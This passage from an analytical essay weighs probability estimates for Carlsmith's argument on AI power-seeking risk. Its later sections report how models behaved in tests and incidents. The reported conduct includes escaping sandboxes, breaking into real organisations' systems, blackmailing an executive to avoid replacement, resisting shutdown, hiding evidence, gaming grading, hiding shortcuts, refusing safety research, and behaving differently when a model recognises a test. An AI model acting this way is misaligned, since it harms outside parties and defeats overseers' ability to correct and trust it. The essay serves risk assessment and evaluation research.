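The superforecasters' answers to some extra questions are harder to reconcile. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half their figure for APS systems by the same date. The two terms have different definitions, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference could justify such a large gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

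Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of his own view but didn't move far toward theirs. He found little in the written reviews to change his mind, and he wasn't sure how much to trust a forecasting record on questions this distant. Some evidence about such records comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. This is a reason not to prefer either group automatically, though accuracy over three years is limited evidence about forecasts for 2070.

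### Changing only the power-seeking premises

The totals mix doubts about power-seeking with doubts about everything else. To separate them, we can keep Carlsmith's numbers for the other four premises, which multiply to 0.198, and substitute each reviewer's numbers for the two power-seeking premises:

risk = 0.198 × P(Alignment Difficulty) × P(High-Impact Failures).

| Whose power-seeking premises | Product of the two | Carlsmith's total with these figures | Reviewer's own total |
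|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 67.5% | 13% | 65% |
| Lifland | 67.5% | 13% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 52% | 10% | 12% |
| Nanda | 44% | 8.7% | 9% |
| Wallace | 28.5% | 5.6% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 26% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 26% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 20% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 14.5% | 2.9% | 1% |
| Anonymous engineer | 8% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 7.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.03% | 0.006% | 0.00002% |

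Excluding Thorstad's, the substituted totals range from 1.5% to 13%, a ninefold difference, while the same people's own totals differ by a factor of about 160. So most of the disagreement in this group comes from the other four premises, or from estimating the total in some other way.

The clearest case is Aschenbrenner, who agreed exactly with Carlsmith about both power-seeking premises but reached a total a tenth as large. He expected APS systems to take longer to build, and thought that many competing systems and help from AI would make failures fairly easy to correct. He also thought that AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, or even values better than ours.

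The superforecasters' estimates show a similar pattern. Substituting their estimates for the two power-seeking premises lowers Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 2.9%. Substituting only their estimates for Disempowerment and Catastrophe instead lowers it to about 0.3%. They considered Alignment Difficulty more likely than he did. Their 40% for Catastrophe is partly a moral judgment about how bad a world run by AI systems would be, which is one reason Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to them on it.

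Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other four estimates would need to give the two power-seeking premises a combined probability of about 5% to get the risk below 1%, for example by assigning them 10% and 50%. That is skeptical but not extreme, and Garfinkel came close to it. Getting the risk below 0.01% requires a combined probability of about one in 2,000, and only Thorstad's estimates are that low.

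### What a low number means

Someone can assign a low probability to a power-seeking premise without doubting instrumental convergence. Garfinkel's and the anonymous engineer's probabilities for the two premises, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, have almost the same product, but for different reasons. Garfinkel was skeptical of Carlsmith's instrumental convergence hypothesis as stated, and thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI systems that don't seek power. His 15% for Alignment Difficulty fits those doubts. The engineer gave that premise 80% but gave High-Impact Failures only 10%, expecting early warnings and feedback to lead people to fix problems before they did so much damage.

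A reviewer can also doubt power-seeking and still assign high probabilities. Levinstein pointed out that humans aren't especially power-seeking, yet his probabilities for both premises are higher than Carlsmith's. Wallace suspected that people won't learn to build APS systems without coming to understand AI goals and motivations. If so, alignment would be easier whether or not power is useful for most goals.

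Doubts about the strength of the tendency can also lower estimates for other premises. Someone who expects AI systems to seek a little extra power, but not control of the world, could accept both power-seeking premises and give Disempowerment 5%. The substitution above would miss that doubt. The superforecasters' low figure might therefore reflect some skepticism about strong instrumental convergence, as well as confidence that people would stop a takeover.

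Reviewers who disagreed about a premise may also have interpreted it differently. Carlsmith acknowledges this possibility and considers the overall probability of disempowerment less ambiguous. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The anonymous academic's very low probability for Catastrophe may come from a misreading.

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model and led to a workshop where the same problem came up. Participants took Alignment Difficulty to mean that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned and that any given deployed one might well be. Carlsmith's wording is instead about how hard it is to build aligned systems compared with misaligned ones that someone would deploy. Participants also weren't sure whether money spent on defenses should count toward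 the $1 trillion of damage, or how a quiet takeover through persuasion and economic pressure would fit a premise about damage.

### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Carlsmith's own risk estimates range from about 0.1% to 40%, and unremarkable probabilities for the premises can produce that range. Six premises at 32% each give a risk of about 0.1%, and six at 86% each give about 40%.

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow argued that this uncertainty should lower our estimate of the risk. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The survey had no 2070 deadline and covered only catastrophes from out-of-control AI. A computer then picked a random respondent's answer for each premise separately, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

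About half of the resulting risks were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. A single very low answer makes the product small, even when the other answers are high. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from the usual method of multiplying typical answers.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%. To see how the two differ, suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 20%. The geometric mean of odds is about 1.6%. But out of 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence, 500 would have the lower risk and 500 the higher, and about 100 would end in catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe is about 10%, which is the ordinary average.

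*A model based approach to AI existential risk* makes this objection more generally. For two uncertain premises with probabilities x and y,

average of xy = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y.

If the two are independent, their covariance is zero, and spreading out our estimates without changing their averages lowers the median risk but leaves the average risk unchanged. In the interactive model, adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's numbers lowered the median from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. If we list the conditions for survival instead of the steps to catastrophe, the same uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival. The drop in median risk therefore depends on how we set up the argument and isn't evidence that the world is safer.

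Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we haven't seen any alien civilizations. The method works there because the probability that there are none depends on how much of the distribution is close to zero. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on the mean instead.

Another problem is that the method picks each answer separately, so one estimate can mix different people's answers. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44% and Thorstad's to almost zero, so someone who thinks each man is equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 22%. Choosing between them separately at each premise gives an average of 4.4%. Three-quarters of the random combinations include Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty, his 0.5% for Disempowerment, or both, and almost none match either man's full set of answers.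 When Froolow kept each survey respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Froolow agreed that correlation between the answers was the analysis's biggest limitation.

Froolow was right that the spread is worth knowing, because it shows how much we could learn. Suppose someone isn't sure how strong instrumental convergence is, and thinks the right figure for Alignment Difficulty is equally likely to be 75% or 5%. The average is 40%, so with Carlsmith's other numbers the total risk estimate is still 5.1%. But evidence that showed which figure was right would move the total to 9.6% or 0.6%. Someone already sure of 40% would have much less to gain from the same research.

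### Bringing the numbers up to date

Treating Timelines and Incentives as settled raises Carlsmith's original total to about 10%. It would raise Wallace's total from about 2% to 21%, because he had given Timelines a probability of only 10%. But the product of the superforecasters' medians would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%, because they already thought both premises likely.

The step is well supported. Companies now deploy AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the Claude agent in Christiano's example found ways around a person who got in its way. Among 59 people who attended a February 2026 meeting for leaders in existential risk, the median estimate gave AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs an even chance of arriving by 2033. They are an unusually worried group, but 2033 is well before 2070.

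The main reason not to treat both premises as certain is the definition of an APS system. Such a system has to understand what gaining power would do for it and use that understanding in its plans, so forecasts about AGI or automation don't apply directly. A skeptic could accept that companies will build AGI and still doubt that they will build APS systems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that most experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But those warnings concern the next few years, and the Timelines premise only has to hold by 2070.

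Settling the first premise early could also change the estimate for the third, Alignment Difficulty. One reason Carlsmith didn't put it higher was that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling AI systems' objectives. If APS systems arrive within a few years, researchers will have much less time. Raising the estimate from 40% to 50% for this reason would bring the updated total to about 12%. Better evidence that training removes power-seeking could instead lower the estimate.

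### Newer forecasts

Recent surveys mostly cover outcomes that don't match Carlsmith's premises. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave each of 18 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a tenth of the damage that High-Impact Failures requires. The risks also included unemployment and environmental harm, which don't need AI systems to seek power. These figures can't replace Carlsmith's 65%, but they suggest that many experts expect serious damage from AI soon.

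The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question closer to the final outcome, about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. But such a catastrophe could leave the survivors in control, and humanity could be permanently disempowered without that many deaths.

Some people still estimate the risk claim by claim. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* updates an estimate from a year earlier, which combined 11 claims to get about 37.5% and then cut this to 3.38% to allow for biases and for considerations outside the list. The estimate rose to 17.42% partly because some of the 11 probabilities changed. In the first version, the final adjustment lowered the estimate more than tenfold, so a careful estimate for each premise may matter less than how far someone trusts the whole argument.

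Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to the same question, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls. The models' 10% is therefore not independent support for the 10% that Carlsmith's updated numbers give.

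## What tests of current models have measured

Most of these estimates date from before AI agents could work unsupervised for hours at a time, so the forecasters had little evidence of how such agents behave. Researchers have since built tests that tempt a model to overstep. A model's measured rate is the share of test scenarios in which it shows the behavior being tested. In 2026, some models also overstepped on the real internet.

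A model that breaks a rule could be after quite different things:

- **Working around an obstacle.** The system breaks a rule, or takes access that nobody gave it, to finish a task that somebody assigned.
- **Keeping itself running.** The system resists shutdown, replacement or a change to its goals.
- **Seeking lasting influence.** The system tries to get resources or control that it will still have when the task is over.

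Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking is broad enough to include some behavior of the first kind. If a system puts too much weight on finishing its task and so takes a password its designers didn't mean it to have, it isn't practically PS-aligned, because the password gives it a little power. Alignment Difficulty therefore doesn't require systems that aim to survive or rule. But that premise is about how hard it will be to build safe APS systems, and a measured rate of 3% or 30% in a current model isn't an estimate of the probability that the premise is true.

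Reckless systems could in principle do the damage that High-Impact Failures requires without pursuing any goal beyond their tasks. Disempowerment is harder to reach this way, because a system that steals a password only to finish a task is unlikely to take power from people permanently. That premise requires lasting influence or a great many smaller seizures of power, and resistance to shutdown would make either harder to correct.

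### Breaking rules to finish a task

Developers often run AI agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. Testers give the model a routine task in a sandbox they have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

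Reaching outside the sandbox is weak evidence of misalignment by itself, because an agent that finds an open route may not realize that anyone meant to close it. What the agent does next is more informative. Simple measures, such as telling the model about the sandbox and its rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. For a model that did so in a third of cases, that reduction would leave a rate of about 1.3%. This result fits better with models that take whatever route to the goal seems open than with models determined to get out, which would have little reason to care about a description of the rules.

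Anthropic also used a deliberately weakened sandbox to test Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026.

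The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much. Even if every scenario were independent, telling two such rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 60,000 scenarios per model. The drop from 39% is large enough to matter, since it was more than twelvefold and took about five months. Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment in the new model as low. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, although he disputes another of the company's risk judgments.

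Mythos 5 was also the model in Christiano's example. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had given it a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed it to use the internet, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes the behavior as severe overreach and dishonesty.

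Even so, these actions were all steps toward finding the piece of data the testers had asked for. An agent can therefore show the first kind of behavior, even to the point of doing things that would be crimes if a person did them, without showing any sign of the third.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes milder cases that came to light the same month, involving actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. It sorts the actions into four groups: running commands on a server with a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required payment or a token, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It gives no rate for any group, so the cases show that the behavior happens but not how common it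 is.

Most of the cases fit the first kind well. In one, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis and ran commands on a university's server. In another, Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls this "persistence", which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains as working around a restriction instead of stopping.

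The case that drew the most attention doesn't fit any of the three kinds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that they didn't forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If that is right, the tip is a good reason to supervise AI agents more closely, but it is almost no evidence about power-seeking.

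### Four break-ins and an attempt to reproduce them

In September 2026, Anthropic published a much more detailed study of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

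To look for other incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. These figures don't give a meaningful incident rate, because Claude probably had no way to reach the internet in many of the transcripts.

The models differed in what they seemed to know:

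- Mythos 5 kept stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An unreleased research model concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet. When it realized its mistake, it stopped.
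- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding that it couldn't.

In July, Anthropic treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had reasoned that everything was simulated. By September it no longer trusted that explanation. Its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when it saw clues that the attack was unauthorized. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

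Anthropic blames biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue) and recklessness (continuing even when this could cause harm). A reckless agent gives too little weight to the people it might hurt, which is a fairly serious fault. But under Thorstad's distinction, this is still far from underweighting the disempowerment of humanity, because an agent would have to disregard far more to take over the world than to break into a company.

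The researchers then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, an exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%. Before acting, both always stated that their environment was simulated, which was true here, so it isn't clear how many of those actions they would have taken against a real company.

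The later models' lower rate agrees with the drop in the sandbox tests. But 30% and 3% are both rates for recent Claude models, and the tenfold gap comes at least partly from the design of the tests. An exercise that can't be solved without breaking the rules puts far more pressure on an agent than a routine task with a helpful file nearby, so a single figure for how often Claude misbehaves would be meaningless.

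Other companies' models have done this too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bot Mutiny also links to a report that Google's Gemini got into three real companies' websites during a security test in May. Google says the model stopped each time. More of the published detail is about Claude because Anthropic has published more, so the difference is weak evidence that Anthropic's models behave worse.

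### Keeping itself running

None of the 2026 incidents seems to have involved a model trying to stay in operation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment or deliberately try to escape. The early Opus 4.6 even tried to give up. The best-known evidence for self-preservation comes from two sets of experiments in 2025, and the results of both need careful interpretation.

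Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in what it called agentic misalignment scenarios. Each model worked for a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and access to the company's email. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

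Blackmail to prevent replacement belongs to the second kind, but in the version with those rates, the executive's plans also conflicted with the goal the company had given the model. A model that cared only about that goal would have had the same reason to prevent its replacement. Other versions separated the two, and either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could be enough to produce harmful behavior. So the results are some evidence that models will act to preserve themselves, as well as evidence that they will protect a goal.

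The rates are high because the researchers designed scenarios that left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement and put the compromising information in front of it. Anthropic reported no evidence of such behavior in real deployments at the time. It also found that Claude misbehaved more when the model said the situation was real than when it said the situation was a test.

Later results are hard to compare. Anthropic expanded the scenarios to include attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, but it had stopped publishing full results for them by the release of Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model remarked on being in a test so often that its behavior there couldn't be trusted as a guide to real situations. We therefore can't treat a low blackmail rate for that model as a sign of progress.

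The second set of experiments came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could continue. In some versions of the experiment, a model did this up to 97% of the time, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

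This is very close to Omohundro's chess robot. It also shows how the first two kinds of behavior can overlap. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish a math problem is keeping itself running, but only for as long as the problem lasts.

The models may have resisted shutdown because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and didn't know which instruction took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, examined this possibility in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. The wording and position of the instructions also made a large difference in Palisade's own experiments. A strong desire to survive shouldn't depend that much on wording. The result is still a little worrying by Carlsmith's standard, which concerns the inputs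 a system will actually receive, because many of those will be ambiguous.

### Whether anything reaches lasting influence

None of these tests or incidents clearly shows the third kind. Mythos 5 came closest in the incident with the public repository. It needed an account to publish its software and contact details to get the account, and when it couldn't get those details for free, it looked for money to pay for them. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, but the model stopped looking for money when it found a free alternative. Anthropic found no evidence in the four incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents or of attempts to evade oversight.

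That last finding did not hold in the UK AISI exercise, where the same model hid evidence from a software maintainer. An influence-seeking system would need to be able to hide evidence, but the model did so to serve a short exercise, which doesn't necessarily mean it was seeking power beyond it.

The most direct test of something like the third kind comes from Google. A system that wanted lasting influence would benefit from disabling its developers' monitoring, so testers can give a model the chance and see whether it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

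The strength of a result like this depends on the number of trials. If a behavior doesn't occur in 1,000 independent trials, we can be fairly confident that its rate in that test is below about 0.3%. With 100 trials, the limit is about 3%.

The same account describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model only by what it wrote would have concluded that it had improved. This matters more for influence-seeking than for blackmail or break-ins, because testers can see an agent break into a server but often have to infer a long-term aim from its reasoning.

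Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 in ordinary use and found that it overstepped in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In these incidents the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. This rate isn't comparable with the 30% from the simulated break-in, which is a share of whole runs of an exercise that nobody could complete honestly, rather than of individual responses in everyday work.

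Another approach tests whether models misbehave for the reasons a power-seeking planner would have. UK AISI identified 12 features of a situation that might affect a model's behavior and varied them independently in 11 test environments, over more than 600,000 runs in total. Some features were strategic. For example, if a model deletes important messages less often when the situation makes clear that people are watching, its behavior probably depends on whether it will be caught. A calculating agent would have no particular reason to care about the other features.

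Across 23 models, strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behavior, and strategic features didn't become more important as models became more capable. This counts against the simple view that misbehavior turns into scheming as AI improves. But strategic features still explained a substantial share of the behavior, and there was some evidence that newer models respond more strongly when their goals conflict with others' goals.

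Two benchmarks from 2025 tried to measure the subgoals themselves. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, which describes situations where a model could copy itself, acquire resources or avoid shutdown, and has another model judge the response. In one case, a model told to make money tried to replicate itself. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but it tests their answers rather than their actions, as Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o did.

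*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what models do. It gave them simulated tools in 5,874 scenarios about hacking, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation. In each scenario, the model had a task, a safe tool and a forbidden tool that worked better. The researchers increased the pressure, for instance by shortening deadlines, threatening the model with replacement or offering it more autonomy. Under the highest pressure, o3 chose the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%.

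Because this test offered the model more autonomy, it is one of the few in which a model could gain something that might outlast its task. But the forbidden tool was also the easiest way to do the work, so a model that chose it may have cared only about finishing. To isolate a desire for influence, researchers would have to offer power that didn't help with the task, or that made the model do worse at it, and see whether the model took the power anyway.

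## From test results to premise probabilities

Even a test that isolated a desire for influence would measure only how often one model showed that desire in scenarios the testers chose. Carlsmith's premises are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet and the inputs those systems will receive.

The probability of a premise can therefore differ greatly from a measured rate. If a model oversteps in 30% of scenarios but any developer could fix this with a week's work, Alignment Difficulty is probably false. If another model oversteps in one scenario in 10,000 and nobody can find out why, the premise could easily be true.

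Someone still has to turn test data into a judgment about risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does this mostly by intuition, although he usually agrees with its decisions. Bayes' rule makes clear which judgments matter, though people still have to make them.

### Updating on a reassuring result

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a premise after a new result:

P(premise given result) = P(premise) × P(result given premise) ÷ P(result).

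Suppose someone gives Alignment Difficulty a 50% chance, and then a new model passes a test for misaligned behavior. They think the model had a 30% chance of passing if the premise is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the premise is true in 500, and the model passes in 150 of those. It also passes in 400 of the 500 worlds where the premise is false. So the premise is true in 150 of the 550 worlds where the model passes, or 27%.

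But models may recognize the test and behave well because of it. If that raises the chance of a pass to 70% in worlds where the premise is true, the model passes in 350 of those worlds and in 750 altogether. The probability of the premise is then 47%, so we have learned almost nothing from the test. The table also shows the same calculation starting from Carlsmith's 40%.

| How often models recognize the test | Chance of a pass if the premise is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 40% |
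|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 30% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| Often | 70% | 80% | 47% | 37% |

With the other probabilities in Carlsmith's list unchanged, a pass would lower his original overall estimate from 5.1% to 2.6% if models rarely recognize that they are being tested, but only to 4.7% if they often do.

The rule also applies to bad results. With the figures for a test that models rarely recognize, a failure would raise the probability of the premise from 50% to 78%. Anyone who would find a failure alarming therefore has to find a pass at least a little reassuring. If a pass is just as likely whether the premise is true or false, so is a failure, and the test provides no evidence about the premise.

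Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one only if the model could have failed them for different reasons. If the tests are independent and the 30% and 80% figures apply to each, two passes would lower the 50% to 12%. But if the model passed both because it recognized both as tests, the second pass adds very little evidence.

All of these likelihoods are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. People who disagree about what a test result means mostly disagree about what the real likelihoods are.

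### Scenarios built to tempt a model

Testers look for situations that bring out bad behavior, so their results can overstate how often it happens in ordinary use. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI, which runs such tests itself, go further in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

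A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected impressive moments like this without checking how often they would happen by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in AI research:

- **Anecdotes.** People often cite a story in which GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to them about being blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model.
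- **Missing comparisons.** In a study of models that cheated at chess, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.
- **Unclear theory.** A model with conflicting instructions about shutting down might waver between them. It might also waver if somebody told it to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.
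- **Exaggerated descriptions.** Researchers write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming". An actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be harmless offstage.

Misbehavior in a contrived scenario is weak evidence for a premise when the model would probably misbehave whether or not the premise is true. Suppose the chance of blackmail in a staged office drama is 95% if Alignment Difficulty is true and 80% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, seeing the blackmail then raises the probability of Alignment Difficulty from 50% to only 54%.

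This criticism is strongest against the staged scenarios. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems, and their paper predates the incidents of 2026. UK AISI's hacking exercise was artificial, but nobody wrote the software maintainer into it to give the model a chance to misbehave, so what the model did there is harder to dismiss as role-play.

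High stakes don't make a test more informative, so Summerfield and colleagues are right to reject the argument that we should accept even poor evidence of scheming because the danger is so great.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, so a measured rate can also be too low. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for sabotage by four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Each task, such as preparing training data or choosing a monitor for another AI system, gave the models ways to do the work badly on purpose. An automatic grader flagged some cases as attempted sabotage, but all those that people checked were false alarms.

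Souly and colleagues warn that they might have missed a model with a real tendency toward sabotage, because it might act only when it was very confident of not getting caught. Two of the Claude models also often refused to help with safety research, including research that would reduce models' autonomy. Open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, since developers can see it and respond, but it isn't quite how a system indifferent to AI models' independence would behave.

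In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by late 2026, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests differed, so the figures don't measure a trend precisely, but testers can no longer assume that the newest models mistake a test for real work.

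A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits and linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures don't show how the choices changed, or by how much. Without knowing this, we can't tell whether the 30% or the 70% in the example above is closer to the truth.

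*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a programming environment designed to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

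The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which isn't quite the same as the model detecting a test by itself. But another of peralice's findings fits the same explanation. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Opus 5.5 on a set of obvious traps, yet it seemed to exploit accidental scoring flaws in an ordinary programming task about as much. If this holds more widely, part of the improvement on tests will not carry over to ordinary use.

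Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in connection with the hacking exercise. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the result misleading only if the model can tell the test from real use. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. On everyday coding tasks, the models they tested could barely tell the simulation from records of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests, partly because few real users ask a model to do such sensitive work.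 If a company later gives a model the same work, the model may suspect a test there too and behave just as well.

A model's belief that nothing is real can also make bad behavior look more innocent than it is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the UK AISI exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that too readily decides that its victims are imaginary during a test could make the same mistake in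 real use.

### Training that hides a behavior

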